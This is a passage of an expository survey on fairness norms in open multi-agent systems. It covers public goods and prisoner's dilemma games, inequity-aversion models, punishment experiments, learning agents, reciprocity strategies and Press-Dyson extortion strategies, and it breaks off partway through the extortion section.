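# Fairness norms in open multi-agent systems: what happens when some agents will not adopt them

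## Background: open systems, fairness norms and the agents that enter

A multi-agent system is a set of agents (programs, robots, people or a mixture) that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. In an open multi-agent system, agents from different builders can join and leave, and no single party controls the design of them all. A designer who builds every agent in a closed system can give them all the same rule for sharing gains and burdens, but in an open system the rule has to work among agents built by other parties, some of whom may have no interest in it.

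### What makes a system open

Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, in *Developing an Integrated Trust and Reputation Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, define a system as open if agents come and go freely and their owners have different aims. They infer that members will probably be unreliable and self-interested, that no agent can know everything about its surroundings, and that no central authority can control everyone. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt list different features in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*. Outsiders do not know the members' internal design, members need not share any measure of overall success, and nobody can predict their behaviour. An entrant is an agent that joins a system whose existing members do not know its aims or strategy. Given these features of open systems, the existing members may not learn them for some time.

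An agent's goals can also change after it joins. *PLATO* (2026), a work on systems whose agents and tasks change, uses the term "frame openness" for changes in an agent's goals, preferences or capabilities. Checking an agent when it enters gives little information about such changes.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) gives an everyday example from road traffic, in which a driver waiting for another car to leave a parking space blocks the cars behind. The driver would let them pass if none of them would take the space. Unless they can credibly promise not to, everyone waits.

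The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol creates a similar situation among AI agents. It is an open standard that lets agents from different companies find one another and hand over tasks. An agent publishes a card that lists its abilities and how to contact it, and another company's agent can read the card and delegate work without a human arranging the match. The card does not show how the agent will behave once it has the task. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the standard, and it is already used in supply chains and financial services.

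An outside view is more reserved than the project's own account. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted a selection of companies and found that few deliberately connect agents to one another, even inside a single organisation. They sort deployments into tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent; in the second, several organisations accept a shared framework; in the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no governing body. Parts of the later tiers already exist. Pactum's software negotiates with suppliers on Walmart's behalf, though humans still negotiate for the suppliers. Since January 2026, some Australian cardholders have been able to authorise an AI agent to complete purchases through Mastercard's Agent Pay.

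### What a fairness norm consists of

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, define a norm by the conduct it prescribes, a test for deviation, and a response to deviation. Their formal version covers two players. The test *p*(*h*) determines whether an agent should treat *h*, everything it has observed so far, as containing a deviation. The agent follows a policy that complies with the norm while *p*(*h*) is false, and a punishment policy when it is true.

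Suppose five boats fish the same lake. The prescribed conduct is that no boat lands more than 10 tonnes a season. The test is a weighing at the quay, and the response is that a boat over the limit loses its mooring for the next season. A boat can exceed the limit unnoticed if nobody weighs the catch, and unpunished if nobody acts on the weights. The size of the response also matters because, as Stastny and colleagues explain, an equilibrium in a repeated game corresponds to a norm whose punishments leave a player worse off for deviating than for complying. Losing the mooring would not meet that condition if it cost the boat less than the extra fish earned.

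This definition does not require a norm to be fair, so "the first boat always takes half the fish" could be a norm. A fairness norm is one that determines how the parties divide gains and burdens. To choose among divisions, Stastny and colleagues use welfare functions, which are formulas that rank outcomes by how good they are for everyone together. One welfare function adds up all the payoffs, and another uses only the lowest.

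### Who enters

A compliant agent follows the norm in force. In the fishing example, it lands its 10 tonnes whether or not anyone is weighing the catch.

A self-interested agent follows the norm only when doing so raises its own payoff. When the scales are staffed and it could lose its mooring, it also lands 10 tonnes, so observers cannot tell it from a compliant boat until the scales break.

An exploiter chooses its strategy to take advantage of other agents' restraint. It chooses this lake because the other boats hold back, and it takes what they leave. An exploiter may also build a good reputation first. Huynh and colleagues mention a service provider that does this and then performs selfishly while customers still expect the old quality.

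A malicious agent may harm others even when it is harmed too. A fishing crew, for example, might cut other boats' nets and lose its own season as a result. A penalty that only removes the profit from cheating gives such an agent no reason to stop, so formal guarantees have to treat malice separately.

Other agents honestly follow a different standard of fairness. Suppose a captain believes that catches should be in proportion to crew size, and openly lands 14 tonnes for a large crew. The scales at the quay would show the same weight for a cheat, or for a captain who made a mistake. Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable specification of open multi-agent systems*, point out that members of an open system may fail to conform inadvertently as well as by choice. The weight is therefore weak evidence about which kind of agent landed the catch, and a punishment that suits an exploiter may start a feud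 with the honest captain.

Partial compliance means that some members follow the norm and others do not. Designers of an open system should expect this to be normal.

### Four small games

Researchers study these situations with simple games. The numbers below are small enough to check by hand.

**The shared fishery.** Five boats fish a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever remains at the end of a season doubles before the next, up to that limit. If each boat lands 10 tonnes, the 50 left grow back to 100, and the boats can continue indefinitely. If one boat lands 25 tonnes while the other four keep to 10, 35 tonnes remain after the first season and grow to 70. After the second, 5 remain and grow to 10. The overfishing boat has landed 50 tonnes in two seasons, as much as it would have landed in five by complying. The compliant boats have landed 20 tonnes each, and all five face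 a nearly empty lake.

In one version of the public goods game, four agents receive 10 coins each and may put any number into a common pot. The pot is doubled and split equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 20 coins. If one agent keeps its 10, the other three put in 30, which doubles to 60 and gives each agent 15, so the one that kept its coins ends with 25. Each contributed coin returns only half a coin to its giver, so an agent always ends with more by holding back. But if all hold back, each is left with 10. The other three can respond to a free-rider by withholding too, but that hurts any who still contribute as much as it hurts the free-rider.

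In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row agent's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

All three games are social dilemmas, in which each agent does better by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, separates two motives for defecting. Greed is the wish to gain by exploiting a cooperator, here for a payoff of 5 instead of 3. Fear is the wish to avoid cooperating alone, here for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. An agent that defects on first meeting may be acting on fear, with no plan to exploit anyone.

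In the ultimatum game, one agent proposes how to split $10 with another. If the other accepts, they split it that way. If it rejects the offer, both get nothing. These zero payoffs are the disagreement point, which is what the parties receive if they don't agree. A responder that cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer that expects this should offer the least it can. People rarely play this way. *Fairness in multi-agent systems* (De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, 2008) cites an analysis of many experiments in which proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Studies of small societies found different figures, but the minimal offer was rare there too.

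De Jong and colleagues also present a model that explains the refusals. The responder's satisfaction is its money minus a penalty for having less than the proposer, weighted by *a*. The responder rejects any share below *a*/(1 + 2*a*) of the total. With *a* = 1, the threshold is a third, or about $3.33 out of $10. The threshold never exceeds half, however large *a* becomes.

### Equilibrium, efficiency and repetition

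A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent can raise its payoff by changing only its own strategy. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, because defecting gives each agent a higher payoff whatever the other does.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, because both agents would get 3 instead of 1 if they cooperated. Mutual cooperation is, and so is the outcome in which one agent gets 5 and the other gets 0, because any change that gives the second agent more would give the first less. An outcome can therefore be Pareto-optimal even if it divides the payoffs very unequally.

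Nash equilibrium does not determine how fair an outcome will be either. In the ultimatum game, if the responder will refuse anything under $4 and the proposer offers exactly $4, neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this too is a Nash equilibrium. The responder's rule has all three parts of a norm: a minimum offer, a check against it, and a refusal. The refusal is the weak point because it costs the responder money, and a proposer that doubts the responder will go through with it may offer $1 anyway.

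Repeated play gives an agent a reason to cooperate, because defecting now can lose it its partner's cooperation later. Suppose that, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent's partner cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after. Let *d* be the probability that another round follows. Steady cooperation earns 3 a round, or 3/(1 − *d*) in expectation. Defection earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation does at least as well when *d* is one half or more, so a self-interested agent will comply if it has at least even odds of meeting the same partner again. In an open system, however, an agent can often defect, collect its 5 and leave before meeting that partner again.

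### Two demands that pull apart

If two agents cooperate throughout ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each scores 30, which is the natural fair outcome in a game where both sides have the same options. If one agent always cooperates and the other always defects, the cooperator scores 0 and the defector scores 50. The cooperator's strategy is called exploitable because it lets another agent gain more than the fair outcome would give it, at the cooperator's expense. Any self-interested agent that recognizes this strategy has the same reason to defect, even if it was not designed specifically to exploit others.

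An agent that never cooperates is safe from this. It earns at least 1 a round whatever the other agent does, which is the game's security value, the highest payoff an agent can guarantee itself. But if its partner cooperates in the first round and then copies its previous move, the defector earns 5 once and 1 nine times, a total of 14 over ten rounds. It would have earned 30 by cooperating throughout.

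Which of these two crude strategies does better depends on the partners. If a share *s* of partners are willing in this sense and the rest always defect, the constant cooperator averages 30*s* and the constant defector 10 + 4*s*, so cooperation does better once *s* passes about 38%. This supports generosity in a reasonably decent population, provided the population stays as it is. In an open system, anyone can send in a defector to earn 50 points against constant cooperators, and builders will probably notice.

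A good strategy for an open system should therefore cooperate with any willing agent, including strangers, agents that make mistakes and agents whose idea of fairness differs somewhat from its own. It should also give no agent a reason to exploit it. These goals can conflict. Forgiving a first defection helps an agent that defected by mistake, but it also lets an exploiter defect once without punishment. In experiments by Stastny and colleagues, agents that could switch between norms cooperated more often, but they still faced a trade-off between avoiding exploitation and cooperating robustly with a wide range of partners.

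Reid and colleagues lean towards safety, advising organisations to assume that any unknown counterparty may be adversarial, however cooperative it first appears. Taken to its limit, that advice produces the agent that never cooperates, which scores 14 points instead of 30. But they do allow agents to deal with strangers under an explicit policy on which counterparties an agent may engage, at what stakes and after what checks.

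## How a few selfish agents change what fair-minded agents do

An agent that cares about fairness may still refuse to cooperate when others free-ride. Many people, whom economists call conditional cooperators, contribute to a shared project only as long as enough others do. A few selfish members can therefore change what all the others do. Conversely, if members can punish one another, a few fair-minded ones may get a selfish majority to contribute.

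### A model of fair-minded players

The standard model comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. They assume that some players care only about their own money, while others also dislike unequal payoffs. They call this dislike inequity aversion. In a group of *n* players, player *i* has the utility

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − (αᵢ/(*n* − 1)) Σ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − (βᵢ/(*n* − 1)) Σ max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0)

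where *x* is money and each sum runs over all the other players *j*. The parameter α is the weight on being behind others, and β is the weight on being ahead of them. In everyday terms, α measures envy and β measures guilt. A purely selfish player has zero for both. The refusals that de Jong and colleagues explain in the ultimatum game follow from this formula, with α as the weight on the responder's penalty.

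Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind (α) at least as much as being ahead (β). They also keep β between 0 and 1. With two players, someone with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a poorer partner. Fehr and Schmidt consider β = 1 implausible because a player would then be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce its lead. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 is willing to give up a dollar to take $1.25 from someone who is ahead.

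### When one free-rider is enough

In a public goods game with *n* players, let *m* be the amount each player receives for every unit anyone contributes. It is less than 1, so the contributor loses money, but more than 1/*n*, so the group gains. In the game with the doubled pot and four agents, *m* was 0.5.

A player who contributes a unit loses 1 − *m*. If the player is ahead of everyone, contributing also narrows each gap by one unit, which reduces guilt by β, the largest reduction possible. A player with β below 1 − *m* will therefore contribute nothing, whatever the others do. When *m* is 0.4, this includes everyone with β below 0.6, even those who would feel some guilt.

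Suppose *k* players are certain free-riders in this sense, and consider the one who contributes least among those still contributing. For each unit it withdraws, it saves 1 − *m* in money and is rid of envy worth α*k*/(*n* − 1) towards the free-riders. In return, it takes on guilt towards the remaining players. It will keep contributing only if

β(*n* − 1 − *k*)/(*n* − 1) ≥ (1 − *m*) + α*k*/(*n* − 1).

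The smallest α that the model allows is β. Putting that in gives β(1 − 2*k*/(*n* − 1)) ≥ 1 − *m*. Since β is below 1, the inequality fails whenever

*k*/(*n* − 1) > *m*/2.

Above this threshold, the smallest contributor always gains by withdrawing, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. Fehr and Schmidt prove this condition. With four players, a return of 0.4 and one free-rider, the left side is 1/3 and the right side is 0.2, so one free-rider is enough. One is also enough with the doubled pot, where the right side is 0.25.

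The table shows how this happens when each player starts with 20 tokens and contributes all or nothing. It follows a fair-minded player with α = 1 and β = 0.75.

| Free-riders among the other three | Tokens if it contributes | Utility if it contributes | Utility if it withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 29 |
| 1 | 24 | 17.3 | 26 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.7 | 23 |
| 3 | 8 | −12 | 20 |

A fair-minded player will contribute if everyone else does, but prefers to withdraw once another player free-rides. Each withdrawal makes contributing less attractive to the remaining contributors. Everyone, including the free-rider, ends with 20 tokens instead of 32.

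To keep cooperation going, free-riders must be few, and every contributor must also satisfy the stricter condition *k*/(*n* − 1) < (*m* + β − 1)/(α + β). The more a player minds being behind, the fewer free-riders it will tolerate. The player in the table could tolerate one free-rider among twelve others, but not among eleven.

Fehr and Schmidt used ultimatum-game experiments to estimate how common each type is. They put 40% of people at β = 0.6 and the rest at 0.25 or 0. By these estimates, in a typical four-player game with a return of 0.5, all four players would be willing to contribute in only 2.6% of randomly formed groups. Across twelve studies with 1,042 participants, 73% contributed nothing in the final round. This fits the model fairly well, though more people contributed than it predicts.

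The derivation assumes that players know one another's types, which members of an open system do not. Not knowing may not help them much, because contributions also stop if everyone believes that the group contains a free-rider, even if it contains none.

### How punishment reverses the result

Now suppose that players see who contributed what, and can then pay *c* tokens for each token they remove from a player of their choice. A purely selfish player would never pay, but an envious one may if *c* is less than 1, because punishing a free-rider then narrows the gap between their payoffs.

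Fehr and Schmidt show that full contribution can be an equilibrium if the group contains *n*′ "conditionally cooperative enforcers", even if all the other players are selfish. An enforcer needs enough guilt to contribute when others do, meaning β of at least 1 − *m*. It also needs enough envy to make its threat credible:

*c* < α / [(*n* − 1)(1 + α) − (*n*′ − 1)(α + β)].

With four players, a cost of 0.2 and a single enforcer, this requires α above 1.5. If one selfish player keeps its 20 tokens while the others contribute theirs, it ends up with 44 and each of them with 24. The enforcer then pays 5 tokens to remove 25 from the selfish player, leaving each of the two with 19. The selfish player would get 32 by contributing, so it contributes.

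The threat works only if the enforcer would carry it out. Removing one token from the free-rider costs the enforcer 0.2 and narrows the gap between them by 0.8, but also puts the enforcer 0.2 further behind each of the two players who did not punish. Punishing is worthwhile for the enforcer exactly when α is above 1.5. If two enforcers share the cost, each needs an α of only about 0.8 when β is 0.6. By Fehr and Schmidt's estimates, 61% of random groups of four would contain enough enforcers. That figure depends on their simplifying assumption that the most envious people are also the most prone to guilt.

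Envy therefore makes fair-minded players quit sooner in the game without punishment, but it makes their threats believable in the game where they can punish.

Relying on punishment has two weaknesses in an open system. The same conditions also permit an equilibrium in which nobody contributes. Fehr and Schmidt expect players to settle on full contribution because it is efficient and treats everyone alike, but agents from different builders may not share that expectation. Punishment also lowers the group's total if it has to be carried out. In the example, the total falls from 116 tokens to 86, barely more than the 80 the group would have if nobody contributed.

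### Why the game matters as much as the players

In *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, Camerer and Fehr (2006) conclude from such cases that, generally, a selfish minority can bring down cooperation if its behaviour gives the fair-minded majority a reason to imitate it, while a fair-minded minority can produce cooperation if it gives selfish players a reason to cooperate. The number of players of each type is therefore not enough to predict the outcome.

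In the prisoner's dilemma, a small change in the rules can lead a selfish player to cooperate with a fair-minded one. With the same payoffs as before, if they move at the same time, the selfish player defects, so the fair-minded one does too. Suppose instead that the selfish player moves first and its partner sees the move. If the selfish player cooperates, its partner can get 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting, but defecting leaves the selfish player with 0, which causes the partner guilt worth 5β. A partner with β above 0.4 will therefore cooperate. If the selfish player defects, its partner will defect as well. With such a partner, the selfish player gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates.

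Competition can remove this influence. Refusals protect a responder in the ordinary ultimatum game, but they are of little use when someone else is ready to take the deal. Fehr and Schmidt consider a proposer who offers a share of a sum to several responders at once, only one of whom can have the deal. If one responder will accept anything, the others cannot prevent an unequal outcome by refusing, so they may as well accept a poor offer too. Fehr and Schmidt estimate that a group of five has an 83% chance of containing such a responder. In the experiment they compare this with, 71% of players were accepting an offer of zero by the final round.

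### What people do without punishment

*Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) measured how closely people match one another's contributions. In Zurich, 140 students played in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each group member. Students filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three. Their answers could affect what they were paid, so they had reason to be honest.

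By these answers, 55% of the students were conditional cooperators and 23% were free-riders who would contribute nothing whatever the others gave. 12% raised their contributions along with the others' up to a point and then lowered them, and 10% fitted none of these patterns. The same students played ten rounds in groups that changed every round, and their average contribution started at about 8 tokens and fell by roughly 0.6 a round.

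Fischbacher and Gächter found that contributions would decline even without free-riders, because most conditional cooperators match others only partly. The average answer in the tables was about 1 token plus 0.43 for each token that others contribute. If everyone followed that rule and expected each round to repeat the one before, contributions would fall from 8 tokens to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1. The actual decline was slower because people contributed more than their tables implied. In a simulation where players contributed exactly what they expected others to contribute, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens.

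A builder could avoid this source of decline by programming agents to match exactly, but a free-rider would still drive contributions down. Suppose three agents contribute 20 tokens and afterwards copy the average of the other three members, while a fourth always contributes nothing. The three agents' contributions fall by a third every round, to 13.3, then 8.9, then 5.9. A group without punishment needs to keep free-riders out as well as have its members match fully, because the two measures solve different problems.

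### What people do with punishment

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested punishment with 112 students, again using groups of four, 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in an order that varied between sessions. After seeing the contributions, players could assign each other punishment points, each of which removed 10% of the target's earnings from that round. Assigning one point cost the punisher 1 token, and assigning ten cost 30. Some participants stayed in the same group throughout, while the rest joined a new group of strangers every round.

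| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became available and dropped as soon as Fehr and Gächter removed it. In fixed groups, 82.5% of people contributed everything in the final round with punishment, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the final round without it. People mostly punished low contributors, and punished them more the further their contributions fell below the group's average. In fixed groups, those who contributed at least 14 tokens below that level lost an average of about two-thirds of their earnings.

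The strangers are the closer parallel to an open system. They had almost no chance of meeting the same group again, so punishing could not benefit them later, yet they still punished often enough to triple contributions. But they never settled on a common standard. Their final contributions ranged from nothing to everything, and only 14% chose the most common amount, 15 tokens. Apparently, people who meet briefly can agree that free-riding deserves punishment without agreeing on how much is a fair contribution.

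People can also punish those who contribute most. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports public goods experiments with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places people punished high contributors as much as low ones, and in some this cancelled the benefit of allowing punishment. Punishing high contributors was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

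Fehr and Schmidt's model leaves little room for the punishment of cooperators. They acknowledge that some people enjoy being ahead, which would make β negative, but they calculate that such a player would pay to punish a cooperator only if the size of β were at least (*n* − 1)*c*/(1 − *c*). With four players and a cost of 0.2, that is 0.75, which they consider implausibly high. Designers of open systems still have reason to worry, because lowering the cost of punishment to help enforcers also helps malicious agents. At a cost of 0.05, a lone enforcer needs an α of only about 0.18, and a spiteful player needs a β of only about −0.16. A builder could also send in an agent with a β of −1.

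### Inequity aversion in learning agents

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gave these preferences to reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Groups of five agents moved around a grid collecting apples, each worth a reward of 1. In a game called Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and an area picked bare never recovers. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the field to clear waste from the water supply. In both games, an agent can also give up some of its own reward to fine another agent.

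Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares final payoffs, but these agents collect apples at different moments. Comparing rewards at each step would count an agent as behind whenever another agent picked an apple. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running score that faded a little at every step and rose with each reward. An agent's learning signal was its own reward minus α times the average amount by which others' scores exceeded its own, and minus β times the average amount by which its score exceeded theirs. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

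Ordinary selfish learners failed in both games. In Cleanup, groups did well when all five agents had the guilt term, and two agents regularly cleared the waste. Envy did not help, because a fine may discourage an agent from collecting apples but does not teach it to clean. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but envy helped a great deal because agents need only hold back, and a fine can follow as soon as one takes too much.

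In both cases, the benefit of the guilt or envy signal disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed it. They conclude that the signal works as an early warning, because the damage from overpicking or neglected cleaning comes too late for an agent to easily connect it with its own actions.

The games also differed in how many fair-minded agents a group needed. In Harvest, a single envious agent out of five could keep the apples growing by fining the others, much like the lone enforcer in Fehr and Schmidt's proof, but the fines consumed a large part of what the group collected. Groups in Cleanup avoided that waste but needed a large share of guilty agents. Hughes and colleagues describe these agents as "quite exploitable" because they go on cleaning while others eat the apples.

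This method would be hard to transfer to an open system as it stands. Every agent in the experiments could see every other agent's running score, but outsiders may well keep their payoffs private. Builders can also put guilt only into their own agents, and guilt needs to be widespread to work. Envy needs fewer adopters, but the system must then provide a way to fine others and accept the losses.

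### Punishment that adapts to the offender

An enforcer wastes money if it keeps fining an agent that never changes. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called APC that is meant to limit this waste. It has to identify defections and decide how often and how severely to punish them.

Each agent identifies defections by training a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt its own reward most. The network assigns a probability to each action available to the other agent, and an action counts as a defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely. Defection therefore means harm to the observer, which is not quite the same as breaking a shared norm, since taking a fair share of something scarce might also count.

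How often the agent punishes depends on past results. The agent divides time into windows and at first punishes every defection. A window counts as a failure if defections are still common and have either not fallen since the previous window or stayed close to their earlier average. The probability of punishing is then 1 minus the share of past windows that were failures. How severely the agent punishes depends on the network's output. The action with the highest harm score gets the full penalty, and lesser defections get proportionally smaller ones. In a public goods game that allowed partial contributions, contributing nothing had a weight of 1, while the two partial contributions had weights of 0.79 and 0.70.

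In four more complex games, groups in which every agent used APC earned higher group rewards than groups using the existing methods that Tang and colleagues tested. Most of this gain came from identifying defections well. Replacing the trained network with an untrained one cut the group's reward in a foraging game from 439 to 61. Always punishing, instead of adapting how often to punish, left the reward almost unchanged at 439, because agents that learned to avoid punishment rarely needed any. A rival method that rewarded agents for punishing did badly in a two-player coin-collecting game, where both agents learned to punish every action and neither learned to collect coins.

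Adjusting how often to punish matters against agents that do not learn. Against opponents that always defected, an APC agent punished often at first and then cut back, while the version without adaptation kept punishing. Tang and colleagues report how often the agents punished, but not what either side earned. Punishing less often saves the punisher money, but it gives the defector no reason to stop defecting.

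In their public goods game, five agents each hold 1 unit, the pot triples, and a full penalty removes 0.7. An agent gains 0.4 by keeping its unit, so even one member that always punishes would make defection unprofitable. But if an agent defects at a constant rate, the probability of punishment falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter. Once it drops below one in seven for each of the four other agents, their combined fines average less than 0.4 and defection pays. A self-interested learner might start cooperating long before then, and an ordinary learning agent did move towards cooperation in the tests. But an exploiter whose builder knew the rule could keep defecting until the fines became rare.

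APC avoids one problem that enforcers face in Fehr and Schmidt's model. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, a punisher loses as much as its target. An envious player would refuse to punish on those terms, because punishing would not narrow the gap between it and its target. APC agents punish anyway, since a fixed rule determines their penalties and they learn only their other actions. This makes the threat credible to anyone who knows the rule, but a builder must be willing to enter an agent that accepts losses to punish strangers while other members benefit without losing anything.

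## Reciprocity and extortion in repeated encounters

An agent that deals with one partner at a time can punish that partner without fines, by withholding its own cooperation in the next round. Knowing when to start withholding cooperation and when to stop is harder.

### Tit-for-tat and its weaknesses

The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit-for-tat won the first, with 15 entrants, and the second, with 62, as Brembs (1996) recounts in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*. Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, points out that tit-for-tat never outscores its partner in a match. It does well overall because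 it earns 3 points a round with every partner that is willing to cooperate, and a constant defector can take advantage of it only once.

By Brembs's formula, no single type of invader can outscore a population of tit-for-tat agents if the chance of another round is at least two thirds. A chance of one half is enough to deter constant defectors. The higher chance is needed to deter agents that alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earn 5 and 0 in turn because tit-for-tat copies their previous move.

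In an open system the defector can also leave. Brembs describes models in which a defector drops each partner that stops cooperating. If finding a new partner always takes one round, in which the agent earns nothing, the roving defector averages 2.5 a round, and cooperators do better only if their partnerships last more than five rounds. If new partners are available immediately, the defector earns 5 every round. Tit-for-tat cannot prevent this unless agents can learn how a stranger treated its earlier partners.

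Mistakes can also disrupt cooperation between two tit-for-tat agents. If one defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns earning 5 and 0. A second mistake may restore cooperation or lock them into mutual defection. In a very long game, such a pair averages 2.25 a round instead of 3, and making mistakes rarer only delays this loss.

Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections at random. Brembs gives one third as the best forgiveness rate with these payoffs. A partner that defects once gains 2 points, but loses 3 in the next round if it is not forgiven. At that rate the expected loss is also 2, so any more generosity would make occasional defection profitable. Even so, a constant defector earns 2.33 a round from the generous agent and leaves it with 0.67, below its security value of 1.

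Under another rule, win-stay, lose-shift, an agent repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. If one of two such agents defects by accident, both defect in the next round, earn 1 each, and return to cooperating in the round after that. But against a constant defector, such an agent cooperates every other round, so the defector averages 3, as much as it would get by cooperating.

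### Why no rule is safe from every mix of invaders

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread by earning more. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that no deterministic strategy is stable in this sense when the game is likely enough to continue.

The argument has two strategies invade a tit-for-tat population together. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Among tit-for-tat agents, tit-for-two-tats earns the same as they do, since nobody defects. When a few suspicious agents are present, tit-for-tat gets caught in alternating retaliation with them and averages 2.5 per round, while tit-for-two-tats ignores the first defection and earns 3 per round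 from then on. The more tolerant rule therefore spreads. Once it is common, an agent that defects every other round never triggers retaliation and averages 4 per round, while its tolerant partner averages 1.5.

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a simpler path from cooperation to defection. Unconditional cooperators do as well as tit-for-tat agents when playing among them, so their number can grow by chance. If enough of them accumulate, constant defectors can invade by exploiting them. Every Nash equilibrium of the game is open to this kind of indirect invasion, and simulated populations cycle between cooperation and defection. García and van Veelen expect little help from cleverer strategies and think the level of cooperation depends more on which new strategies keep appearing.

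In an open system, new strategies come from the people who build the agents. A builder whose agent has met only cooperators for months might well simplify it by removing the code for retaliation, and nothing would go wrong until a defector arrived.

The instability result has an exception. According to *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, a deterministic strategy can be stable if agents always have some chance of making a mistake and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible history. Mistakes regularly trigger retaliation, so an agent that has lost the ability to retaliate does worse than the rest.

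### How one player can dictate the terms

Tit-for-tat ties its partner's score to its own, so the two scores come out equal in a long match. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a player can also impose an unequal relation between the scores without the partner's consent.

Press and Dyson's strategies depend only on the last round. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating: *p*₁ after both players cooperated, *p*₂ after the player cooperated and its partner defected, *p*₃ after the player defected and its partner cooperated, and *p*₄ after both defected. Press and Dyson called these strategies zero-determinant because they used determinants to prove their result, but a shorter argument also works.

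Let *v*₁ to *v*₄ be the shares of rounds that end in each of these four outcomes over a long game. The player cooperates in a share *v*₁ + *v*₂ of all rounds. Working from the previous round's outcome, the same share is *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃ + *p*₄*v*₄. Subtracting one from the other gives

(*p*₁ − 1)*v*₁ + (*p*₂ − 1)*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃ + *p*₄*v*₄ = 0.

This is true whatever the partner does, and the player chooses all four coefficients. Suppose the player sets each coefficient to *a* times its own payoff in that outcome, plus *b* times its partner's payoff, plus a constant *c*. The equation then becomes *as*ₓ + *bs*ᵧ + *c* = 0, where *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ are the average scores of the player and its partner. The partner's moves still affect both scores, but the scores always satisfy this equation.

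The probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, which rules out some relations. A player can fix its partner's score at any value from 1 to 3, but it cannot fix its own.

An extortioner imposes the relation *s*ₓ − 1 = χ(*s*ᵧ − 1), where χ, which Press and Dyson call the extortion factor, is greater than 1. Mutual defection gives each player 1, so the extortioner's gain above that level is χ times its partner's. For a factor of 3, each coefficient must be proportional to (extortioner's payoff − 1) − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1). The table shows this calculation with a scale of 1/26. Any scale up to 1/13 would keep the probabilities valid, and Press and Dyson use the midpoint of that range.

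| Last round | Payoffs (extortioner, partner) | Coefficient before scaling | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0, 5 | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 5, 0 | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the partner always cooperates, only the first and third outcomes occur. The balance equation reduces to 4*v*₁ = 7*v*₃, so both players cooperate in 7 of every 11 rounds and the extortioner defects in the other 4. The extortioner averages 41/11, or 3.73, per round, and its partner averages 21/11, or 1.91. Their gains above 1 are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of 3 to 1.

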